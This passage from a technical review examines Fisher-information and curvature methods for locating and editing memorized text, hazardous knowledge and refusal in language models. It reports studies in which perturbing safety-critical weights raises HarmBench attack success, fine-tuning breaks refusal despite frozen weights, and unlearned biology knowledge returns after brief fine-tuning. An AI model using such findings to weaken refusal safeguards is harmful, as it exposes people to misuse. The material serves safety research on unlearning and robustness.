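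4. Set the remaining coefficients to zero and rotate back to get the edited matrix, $\sum_{\text{kept}}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$.

The predicted increase in loss from deleting one coefficient is $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$, but the procedure sorts by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ alone. Like a raw Fisher score, this ranking does not account for how much of the model's weight lies in a direction.

Memorized text can depend on flat directions because curvature is averaged over many texts, even though earlier research found that memorized examples are unusually sharp, meaning that a small weight change can greatly raise the loss on them. Suppose one direction serves a single memorized passage out of 10,000 texts, with a squared slope of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar, with a squared slope of 1 on every text, averages 1. The first direction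 is 100 times sharper on its own passage but 100 times flatter overall. Merullo and colleagues say that such idiosyncratic directions largely cancel in the average, but squared slopes cannot cancel, so "dilute" would be more accurate.

Their measurements fit this account, although memorized and ordinary text differ only in degree. They used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22, memorized passages produced 23.1% more activation than ordinary text along the half of the directions with the lowest curvature, while ordinary text produced 26% more than memorized passages along the tenth with the highest.

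In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by computing each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. They found no separation between real and noise images in the last layer.

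The data used to compute the Fisher matrix mattered too. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues mislabeled 10% of the real training images. Editing all layers together separated memorized labels from general ability when they computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labeled images, but not when they used a sample of the full training set. They also note that the Fisher matrix describes only small changes to the weights, while deleting directions can change them a lot. They caution against treating their results as a recipe for editing models of any size.

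### How well the deletion works

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, a supervised method, trains a mask over individual weights to raise the loss on memorized passages and keep it low on other text. The other edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split a matrix into components ordered by size, then deletes the smallest ones without using any data. The researchers chose settings that gave the three edited models similar perplexity, then tested the models on memorized passages from the training corpus and on famous historical quotes, which they had not used to train or tune any of the edits.

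| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly (%) | Quotes recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

The trained mask worked on passages like those it was trained on but failed on most of the quotes. The K-FAC and SVD edits generalized much better and performed almost equally well. On the 1-billion-parameter model, K-FAC had a clearer advantage on quotes: the model recited 27.7% of them after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

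The near-tie between K-FAC and SVD weakens the case that curvature found where the 7B model stores memorized text. SVD, which uses no curvature, worked best when it edited layer 21, while the K-FAC edit changed layers 23 to 25. If edits to different layers stop about the same amount of recitation, recitation probably depends on all of those layers, and damage to any of them may be enough to disrupt it.

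The K-FAC edit also needed some supervision. Curvature ranked the directions within each weight matrix without any examples of memorized text. But to choose which matrices to edit, Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and checked how much recitation remained, using half of their 1,000 memorized training passages.

The evidence from vision is stronger. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. Before editing, it gave 81.6% of those images the wrong label it had memorized. Both K-FAC and SVD reduced this to 3.5%. A badly damaged model would also forget its wrong labels, but the edited classifier labeled more of these images correctly, up from 10.5% before editing to 58.9% after SVD and 66.5% after K-FAC. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 67.8% with SVD and 71.7% with K-FAC.

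In the language model, the deletion damaged some abilities besides recitation. The edited 7B model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt. It kept only 74% to 86% on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on math. In one word problem, it reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

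Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the most common kinds of facts hardly changed. The flat directions therefore seem to hold much that the model rarely uses, not only memorized passages. The effect on arithmetic is harder to explain. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the problems, or that precise calculation may rely on narrowly used directions.

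The deletion was also incomplete. When the researchers perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of the edited model's verbatim recitations rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### Writing new facts in the flat directions

*CrispEdit* starts from text that represents the abilities to preserve. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers computed K-FAC factors on Wikipedia samples for one feed-forward matrix in each of five layers. They protected the highest-curvature directions, which accounted for 70% or 90% of the total curvature, and fine-tuned the model on new facts while removing those directions from every gradient. A version for edits that arrive over time also adds the K-FAC factors of each finished batch to a running average, so that later edits avoid overwriting earlier ones.

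The method measures drift with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order part of the change in loss, so the original model need not have reached a minimum of its loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this divergence equals the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs. The method is therefore designed to keep $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ small, which is the same quantity used to interpret Fisher scores.

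The table shows results after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and GSM8K tests grade-school math.

| Method | Edits correct, with a question-answering prompt (%) | Edits correct, question alone (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
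| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit took about four minutes with precomputed curvature, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. However, when the prompt contained only the question, AlphaEdit got more edits right on the other two datasets (50.5% vs. 38.4% and 73.9% vs. 28.4%), though it damaged general ability much more on both. The GSM8K scores come from 200 questions, so CrispEdit's apparent improvement over the original model is within sampling error.

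Adam-NSCL and AlphaEdit are null-space methods that look for weight changes with $\Delta W\,a=0$ for every input $a$ that a layer receives on the preserved text. Such a change doesn't alter the layer's output on that text, so it can't alter the model's output there either. *CrispEdit* proves that every such change has zero curvature, but that a change with zero curvature need not satisfy this condition. For example, if one of a layer's outputs has no effect on later layers, an editor can safely change the weights that produce it, but a method based only on inputs would still rule out most of those changes.

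The proof shows that using curvature allows more edits than requiring $\Delta W\,a=0$, but some of the additional edits are less safe. If $\Delta W\,a=0$ holds exactly, the output stays the same on the preserved text however large the change is. Zero curvature guarantees this only approximately, and only for small changes. In practice, both kinds of method also allow directions that are only close to safe, so the proof doesn't show which works better. Curvature did better in the experiments, at least at preserving general ability.

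### AI Engram and uniform output curvature

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, also rely on a layer's inputs, but they make a stronger claim about location. They say that their method isolates the "memory trace" of a concept in the weights. Let $\Sigma^+$ be the sum of $aa^\top$ over the concept's examples and $\Sigma^-$ the same sum over reference examples. Their estimate of the trace is

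$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^\dagger$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works for matrices with no ordinary inverse. To erase the concept, they subtract a multiple of $W^+$ from $W$. If a layer has one input whose squared activity totals 4 on the concept's examples and 1 on the reference examples, the trace is 80% of the weight.

Kwon and colleagues present a theorem that links this estimate to a projection under the Fisher metric. The theorem uses K-FAC and assumes that $S$, the factor for output gradients, is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means the model's predictions are equally sensitive to every direction in the layer's output. They justify this by saying that gradient information is unavailable when they analyze a model after training. But anyone with the weights can sample labels from the model and compute gradients, as Merullo and colleagues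 did.

Once $S$ is uniform, the Fisher matrix contains only input statistics, so the theorem relates two formulas that both leave out how the layer affects the output. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator doesn't need the assumption and describe the result as a structural equivalence. They also interpret the edit as a natural-gradient step toward forgetting. With the real $S$, that step would be proportional to $S^{-1}W\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^\dagger$, which generally points in a different direction. In *CrispEdit*'s test on a small image classifier, the method that left out output gradients did clearly worse than K-FAC, so the assumption may make edits worse.

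The method differs from the theorem in a second way. The theorem's optimization problem requires the trace to have no effect on reference inputs. In the example with one input, only a trace of zero satisfies this condition, but the estimator removes 80% of the weight. The formula exactly solves a softer problem that trades off effects on the two sets of inputs.

The experiments provide better evidence about location than the theorem does. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU's fictitious authors, the estimated traces were largest relative to the original weights in the query, key and gate matrices. Editing only those matrices worked as well overall as editing every matrix, and leaving them out made unlearning collapse. The full method reduced exact memorization to 0.028, versus 0.095 for the best gradient-based method, but scored 0.645 on privacy, versus 0.955 for the best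 alternative. These results, which don't depend on the link to Fisher information, support the map as a guide to where this edit works.

### What a flat direction means

*CrispEdit* treats flat directions as a safe place to edit, but results from Merullo and colleagues suggest that edits there could damage rare facts and other abilities that contribute little to the average. Tests of broad ability might not detect this damage. CrispEdit preserved performance on GSM8K, even though deleting flat directions harmed arithmetic. One possible reason is that CrispEdit adds to what the weights already contain instead of deleting it. The two methods also edited different matrices. Testing a CrispEdit model on rare facts, such as the names of companies' chief executives, would show whether the damage occurs.

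Neither method supports the claim that high curvature on safety prompts shows where a model stores safety, because both rank directions by their curvature on general text and intervene on the low-curvature ones. Even if curvature were measured on harmful prompts, the high-curvature directions may not be specific to refusal, for the same reason that high Fisher scores may not be.

The closest evidence for the claim comes from another experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. They computed a Fisher matrix on a single training image and deleted its highest-curvature directions from the classifier. The classifier then often misclassified that image, while its accuracy on other images barely fell. High curvature on one example can therefore be used to identify directions that matter specifically to that example. The effect was less specific for the memorized noise images, where deleting nine directions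 computed from one image lowered accuracy on the whole set from 100% to 75.6%.

### Hazardous knowledge and refusal

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, apply K-FAC to hazardous knowledge. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights in proportion to

$$(F_r+\epsilon I)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L_f$$

where $F_r$ is the curvature on the retain set, $\mathcal L_f$ is a loss that rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Instead of forbidding steep directions, K-FADE moves less along them. If the forget gradient is equally large in two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, the weights move about 100 times as far in the second.

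K-FADE took eight such steps on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, editing the feed-forward matrices in layers 3 to 6. On WMDP's four-option questions, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 30.1% for biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% for cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Two existing methods, RMU and ELM, suppressed hazardous answers about as well, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less. Its average KL divergence from the original model was 0.029, versus 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM.

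McKinney and colleagues also compared K-FAC with a diagonal approximation within the same method. On TOFU, K-FAC and EK-FAC caused much less drift on the retain set for the same improvement in forget quality, which is direct evidence that interactions between weights matter for unlearning.

However, K-FADE uses the retain-set curvature to limit side effects, not to locate hazardous knowledge. The forget gradient determines what to change. Adding the forget set to the curvature calculation generally made the edits less specific. The knowledge was also easy to recover, since 200 steps of fine-tuning on related documents restored nearly all of the model's performance on the biology questions.

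No published study appears to have used K-FAC to edit refusal, and *CrispEdit* mentions safety only as future work. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues measured the curvature of refusal but did not edit the model along the directions they found.

Results on memorization may not carry over to refusal, because refusal is one response to many requests, while each memorized passage may have its own directions. Averaging over harmful prompts should therefore reinforce the directions that serve refusal, but averaging over general text would dilute them, as it does for any rare behavior. If 0.1% of texts are harmful requests and a direction has an average squared slope of 1 on them, its overall curvature is only 0.001. Firm refusal lowers this further. In the one-weight model that refuses 99% of the time, the true Fisher score on harmful prompts is about 0.01, which would make the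 overall figure 0.00001.

Deleting flat directions could therefore weaken refusal along with recitation, and CrispEdit could overwrite refusal if its curvature data came only from Wikipedia. Adding harmful prompts to the curvature data might help preserve refusal if they carried enough weight in the average. Researchers could test this by applying each edit to a chat model, with and without those prompts, and measuring the attack success rate.

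## Comparing Fisher scores with attribution and ablation

Unlearning, fine-tuning and editing methods can all succeed even if their ranking of weights or directions is poor. Changing the top-ranked weights and measuring the effect on the behavior tests the ranking more directly. Researchers have done this with several attribution scores, which estimate how much each weight or component contributes to a behavior, but rarely with Fisher scores. How far their results apply to Fisher scores depends on how the two kinds of score are mathematically related.

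### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Deleting weight $i$ changes it by $-\theta_i$. A Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in the loss on a particular answer:

$$\Delta\mathcal L=-\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}+\frac12\,\theta_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i^2}+\dots$$

The SNIP score is the absolute value of the first term, averaged over examples. Replacing the second derivative with the true Fisher score makes the second term $\tfrac12F_{ii}\theta_i^2$. Ablation runs the model without the weight and measures $\Delta\mathcal L$ directly, so it includes every term.

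When weight $\theta_i$ is deleted, the KL divergence between the original and edited models has no first-order term, and its leading term is $\tfrac12F_{ii}\theta_i^2$. A raw Fisher score leaves out $\theta_i^2$. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026), which compares layers by their empirical Fisher scores, states that a higher score means a larger effect only when the changes are small and of equal magnitude. Deletion usually meets neither condition, because it changes each weight by its full value.

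Suppose a model refuses with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1+\theta_2)}},\qquad\theta_1=4,\quad\theta_2=0.5$$

| Quantity | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher score | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| SNIP score, with refusal as the label | 0.044 | 0.0055 |
| Actual increase in that loss after deletion | 0.46 | 0.0071 |
| Second-order estimate of the KL divergence | 0.087 | 0.0014 |
| Actual KL divergence after deletion | 0.42 | 0.0016 |
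| Refusal probability after deletion (0.989 before) | 0.622 | 0.982 |

The Fisher scores are equal because a small change to either weight has the same effect on the sum. Yet deleting $\theta_1$ does far more damage than deleting $\theta_2$. SNIP and the second-order estimate rank the weights correctly because they include each weight's size, but they greatly underestimate the effect of deleting $\theta_1$. The second-order estimate for $\theta_1$ would be only about 0.001 if it used an empirical Fisher score computed from refusal labels.

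The estimates fail because the slope of the refusal loss changes as $\theta_1$ moves to zero. Its magnitude is only 0.011 at the start but 0.38 at the end. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points along the path and multiplying by the path's length, 4, gives 0.457, close to the true increase of 0.463. Integrated gradients applies the same averaging to activations, but it usually scales many of them together, so its scores need not match the effects of removing them one at a time.

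A single gradient can still identify many of the right components. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a first-order gradient score with the exact weight intervention it approximates. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two rankings shared 66% of their top 20 attention heads on average over six tasks. Two random sets of 20 would share about 3%. The gradient score took about 4 seconds to compute, and the exact intervention took 385. The gradient score is therefore useful for choosing candidates, as long as someone then tests them by intervening.

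Equal Fisher scores are more appropriate for predicting damage from fine-tuning. If training lowers $\theta_2$ from 0.5 to -3.5, refusal falls to 0.622, the same as after deleting $\theta_1$. Freezing $\theta_1$ would not prevent this. Choosing which weights to protect by the effect of deleting them would therefore give $\theta_2$ little protection, even though training could reduce refusal by changing it.

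### When single ablations mislead

Ablating one component at a time can miss an important component when another can take over. Suppose the probability of refusal depends on the larger of two weights instead of their sum, with $\theta_1=4.5$ and $\theta_2=4.4$. Deleting $\theta_1$ lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.988, and deleting $\theta_2$ has no effect. Deleting both lowers it to 0.5. Someone who tested the weights separately would conclude that neither matters.

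Fisher scores do only slightly better here. They identify $\theta_1$, with a score of 0.011, but the backup's score is zero. The second-order estimate, which was too low before, is too high here. It predicts a KL divergence of 0.11 for deleting $\theta_1$, while the actual value is below 0.0001.

Ablating groups of components would reveal the backup, but there are too many groups to test. A model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs, and a behavior may have more than one backup.

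The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed component. Suppose a neuron, meaning one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, has an activation of 5 on every prompt. Setting it to zero may disrupt later layers even though the neuron carries no information about the prompt, while setting it to its average value changes nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and of how to corrupt the input could change which components appeared important. An ablation therefore measures the effect of one intervention exactly, but other reasonable interventions may make different components appear important.

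### Adding noise to the top-ranked weights

Qi, Wu and colleagues checked rankings by adding noise to weights in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. Their own score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

$$\mathrm{ESI}_i=\left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

where $S$ is the average safety of the model's responses to harmful prompts and $\sigma(\theta_i)$, the spread of the weights, estimates how much the weight is likely to change. The model writes its own responses to AdvBench prompts, and a separate judge model estimates the probability that each response is safe. Differentiating through a choice of discrete tokens is impossible, so the calculation replaces each choice with a smooth mixture of tokens.

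In the one-weight refusal model, $\partial S/\partial w$ equals $p(1-p)$, which is also the Fisher score. In a real model, the two can differ greatly. A weight that affects only the wording of refusals can have a high Fisher score but almost no effect on the judge's rating.

The table extends the earlier noise test, which perturbed the top-scoring 1% of weights, to more models. It compares attack success on HarmBench for ESI and the most damaging of four other scores: SNIP, Wanda, a gradient score and a score for safety-related neurons.

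| Model | No noise (%) | Random weights (%) | Best other score (%) | ESI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 15.3 | 15.6 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, instruction-tuned | 16.2 | 16.9 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 13.0 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruction-tuned | 20.1 | 21.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
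| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 24.2 |

ESI also needed fewer weights to raise attack success. In Llama-3-8B, adding noise to the 0.1% of weights that ESI ranked highest raised the success rate to 42.4%, more than adding noise to SNIP's top 1% did. An attack counted as successful only if the model fully carried out the harmful request, so nonsense from a badly damaged model would not have counted.

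The reason ESI did better is harder to identify. ESI differs from SNIP in both the quantity it differentiates and how it scales the gradient. If the competing scores used refusals as labels, their gradients would also have been small wherever the model refused firmly.

The test itself may favor some scores over others. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight, so it scores $\theta_1$ eight times as high as $\theta_2$ in the two-weight example, even though the same amount of noise would do equal harm in either weight. ESI does not include the weight's size in this way.

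The results also do not directly confirm the first-order argument behind ESI. If the noise averages to zero, so does the first-order change in safety, because the noise is as likely to push a weight in the safer direction as in the harmful one. The large rise in attack success must then have come mainly from higher-order effects, unless the noise drawn happened to be harmful.

Fisher scores would be a natural addition to this test, although Qi and colleagues did not include them. For independent noise with variance $\tau^2$ in a set $M$ of weights, the predicted average KL divergence is

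$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}\sum_{i\in M}F_{ii}$$

If the noise is small and has the same variance for every weight, choosing the weights with the highest true Fisher scores produces the largest average change in the output distribution. ESI could still do more damage to refusal, since some of that change may affect only wording.

### Deleting weights and freezing them

Wei and colleagues made an early comparison of attribution methods for refusal in Llama-2 chat models. They tested SNIP, Wanda and probing. For probing, they trained a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. In the 7B model, the classifiers for more than half of the 1,024 heads were over 95% accurate.

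A head's probe accuracy was a poor indicator of whether it produces refusals. Deleting between 10 and 300 of the most predictive heads consistently led to lower attack success than deleting weights chosen by SNIP with the utility filter, at the same level of general ability. A head can contain information about harmfulness even if the model does not need that head to refuse. The comparison also favored SNIP somewhat, because SNIP could select individual weights throughout the model, while probing selected only whole attention heads.

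SNIP and Wanda needed the filter too. Without it, deleting the weights that either method ranked highest eliminated refusal but also lowered average accuracy on ordinary tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35.

Wei and colleagues also deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores. This left general ability largely intact and slightly improved resistance to attacks that manipulate how the model samples its answers. Deleting a random 10% of weights caused much more damage, so the low scores were informative in this test.

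Freezing the top-scoring weights gave much weaker results. The researchers fine-tuned the remaining weights on up to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table gives the attack success rate afterward.

| Weights frozen (%) | 10 examples (%) | 50 examples (%) | 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19.2 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights barely helped preserve refusal once training used 50 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. A simpler possibility, illustrated by the two-weight example, is that training lowers the unfrozen $\theta_2$ until it cancels the contribution of $\theta_1$. In either case, a weight can be necessary for refusal even though training can break refusal by changing other weights.

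Qi and colleagues had more success with a stricter version of freezing, in which they trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores. Training Llama-3-8B this way to classify news articles raised attack success on HarmBench by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 10.4 points when they trained a random 10%. Accuracy on the news task was similar, at 90.5% and 89.8%. Since both versions froze 90% of the weights, this is good evidence that the choice of weights mattered. The training data were ordinary task data, so the experiment does not show whether the method would withstand someone deliberately trying to remove refusal.

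### Planting information in known weights

Tests on ordinary models cannot compare a map with the correct answer, because nobody knows where the behavior resides. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, addressed this by planting information in weights that they chose themselves:

1. They took 156 sentences defining people, events and other things that had become well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended.
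2. For each sentence, they randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons and trained only the weights leaving those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence.
3. They gave the trained model and the sentence to each localization method and counted how many of the chosen neurons it found.

The researchers ran a second test on passages that the models had memorized during their original training. They removed the neurons that each method selected, then measured how accurately the models predicted the target passage and other memorized passages.

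Hard Concrete and Slimming, two methods from pruning, learn a mask over all neurons at once to keep the passage intact with as few neurons as possible. Zero-out removes each neuron separately and measures the increase in loss. The activation score multiplies a neuron's activation by the norm of its outgoing weights, which makes it similar to Wanda.

The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B. In the planted test, the researchers trained 1% of neurons and each method selected 1%. In the removal test, they removed 0.5% of neurons.

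| Method | Planted neurons found (%) | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 34.3 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 37.0 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Zero-out | 10.6 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Activation score | 7.8 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every method did much better than chance in both tests, but the learned masks did best. Zero-out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron alone, yet it found fewer than a third as many planted neurons as either learned mask. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing one neuron does not reliably predict the effect of removing many together. Diagonal Fisher scores also rate each weight separately, so they probably share this weakness.

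However, the learned masks were less specific. Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in a similar way. The method may have selected the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could find a separate location for each passage.

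The planted test scores methods on how well they find the neurons whose weights changed, but the model also uses many unchanged neurons to recall the sentence. A method that correctly identifies some of those as necessary would score lower. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained neurons may contribute little.

The planted test would be easy to run with Fisher scores, but the choice of labels would need care. Training continued until the average loss on the sentence was below 0.05, so the model gave correct tokens a probability of about 95% on average. An empirical Fisher score would depend mainly on the tokens the model had memorized least well. Comparing it with the true Fisher would show whether the choice of labels affects how many planted neurons each finds. A safety version could train a chosen set of weights to make the model refuse one new kind of request, then check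 which methods find those weights.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, a later paper, compares several earlier removal methods, including those tested by Chang and colleagues, and reports a trade-off between speed and effectiveness for most of them. Its best method was BalancedSubnet, the trained mask that failed on most historical quotes in the K-FAC editing experiments.

### Maps that go out of date

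Even an accurate map describes a model only at the time the scores are computed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether maps made before fine-tuning help researchers choose which parts of a model to train. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, they mapped circuits, which are connected sets of components that account for performance on a task. They measured each connection's importance by intervening on it, and repeated the measurements during training.

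The circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the model already performed well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving feed-forward layers. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its accuracy on general questions. Training only the 800 components in the original circuit worked better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and feed-forward matrices. Random masks had also done nearly as well as WAGLE's at forgetting.

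Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to outdated maps. To support this, they fine-tuned the whole model, mapped the resulting circuit, and then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This worked considerably better. However, the later map already reflected the result of training the whole model, so its advantage does not prove that the first map failed because the circuit moved. The method is also impractical because it requires completing the full fine-tuning first.

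Static maps appeared more useful for unlearning factual knowledge. The table gives results for hazardous biology knowledge from WMDP and for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the target task.

| Components trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: other accuracy | Induction: forgetting | Induction: other accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
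| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Original circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The original circuit improved forgetting over a random choice by 0.020 for biology but only 0.003 for induction. Chen and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers hold most of the factual knowledge and change less during training, so the original circuit stays accurate for longer. The gain is larger for biology, as they predict, but both gains are small.

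It is unclear how quickly a map of refusal would become outdated. *Localizing Safety Alignment* found that transplanted refusal depended mainly on feed-forward layers, while ESI highlighted both feed-forward layers and attention value matrices in the middle of standard models. SafeAnchor's Fisher directions stayed fairly similar through three tasks, but the method prevented the model from moving along them.

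Some locations do remain useful for a long time. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced memorized passages through the pretraining of Pythia models. For a training step that changes the weights by $\Delta$, they use an exact formula for the change in a passage's loss:

$$\Delta\mathcal L=\left(\int_0^1\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(\theta+t\Delta)\,dt\right)^{\!\top}\Delta$$

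This averages the gradient along the path, just as the five-point calculation did for the deletion of $\theta_1$. Eichin and colleagues used it to find weights that strongly influenced memorization early in training. Intervening on a small set of those weights in the final model removed memorized passages, so locating the weights early was still useful at the end of pretraining. The method requires saved checkpoints and training data, and many developers release neither. Because the Pythia checkpoints lack the optimizer's records, Eichin and colleagues also had to estimate part of each weight update.

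### Tests that include Fisher scores

None of the evidence above comes from Fisher scores. Qi, Wei and Chang and their colleagues did not include them in their comparisons, nor did Li and colleagues in measuring how much masks overlap across datasets. At least one study directly compares Fisher information with an attribution score, but it concerns pruning, not safety.

*F-WANDA* (2026) combines Fisher information with Wanda scores to remove half the weights of Llama 2 models. MMLU accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher than with plain Wanda for the 7B model and 1.4 points higher for the 13B model, with no difference in fluency. The two methods are identical when they must remove exactly two weights from every group of four. Fisher information therefore seems to help set how much to prune from each part of the model, while Wanda scores determine which weights to remove within it.

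The paper also compares ways of computing the Fisher information. On the 7B model, sampling labels from the model gave an MMLU accuracy of 43.2%, statistically indistinguishable from the result with dataset labels. Replacing the average squared gradient with the square of the average gradient lowered accuracy to 41.6% and eliminated the advantage over Wanda. Cai and colleagues use the square of the average gradient in what they call the Fisher version of their unlearning method, so the pruning result is a reason to test the average squared gradient there too.

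Sample size made little difference to accuracy, which was 42.5% with 32 examples and 43.3% with 512, but the two masks could still differ.

The close match between true and empirical Fisher scores may also not extend to refusal, where a firmly aligned model's gradients on its own refusals are very small. Researchers could add empirical Fisher scores to an existing SNIP experiment with little extra computation, since both use the same gradients. Testing the true Fisher would take more computation because it also requires sampling responses from the model.

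## Testing whether a successful intervention shows where a behavior lives

Suppose a researcher changes the weights with the highest Fisher scores and the model stops refusing. It is tempting to conclude that refusal lives in those weights. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The score picks out a particular set of weights.
2. Changing those weights changes the behavior.
3. A comparable change elsewhere would not have changed the behavior as much.

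Papers usually give evidence for the first two and leave out the third, which is often false. Adding a third weight to the two-weight refusal model shows how it can fail. The probability of refusal now depends on $\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3$, with $\theta_1=4$, $\theta_2=0.5$ and $\theta_3=0$. Deleting the third weight has no effect because it is already zero, but lowering it to -4.5 cuts the probability of refusal from 98.9% to 50%. All three weights have the same Fisher score, 0.011. Someone who chose $\theta_3$ by its score and then trained it to stop the model refusing would succeed, even though it had played no part in refusal.

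A successful edit is also weaker evidence for a Fisher map than it looks. A high Fisher score already means small changes to a weight alter the model's output, so editing that weight partly repeats the measurement used to select it.

### Optimized edits at random locations

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the third premise was false in a real language model. They studied truthfulness and chose locations by probing, so their results don't cover refusal or Fisher scores.

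Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads. They probed each head for the difference between truthful and false answers and selected the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. They tried a simple edit from earlier work, which adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on truthful ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this edit worked much better at the selected heads than at random sets of 16 ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$), where it often had no noticeable effect.

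However, the edit and the classifiers both rely on the same activations. If a head's activations barely differ between truthful and false answers, its classifier will be inaccurate and its edit vector will be mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the fixed vector with one trained to make truthful answers more likely than false ones. The trained edit adds

$$\langle a,o\rangle\,W_hb_h$$

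for each selected head $h$, where $o$ holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the head's output matrix, and training sets $a$ and $b_h$.

With this edit, the 16 selected heads did about as well as full fine-tuning, which in this study was a small LoRA update to the attention output matrices in every layer. But the random heads often did just as well, even though the simple edit had failed on them. Wang and Veitch then drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. If the 24 heads are representative, the 95% confidence interval for the share of heads that would work is about 7% to 42%, or roughly 70 to 430 heads.

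The single-head edits are less local than they sound. The added vector has to pass through the chosen head, but according to the formula, $a$ can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer to set the strength of the edit.

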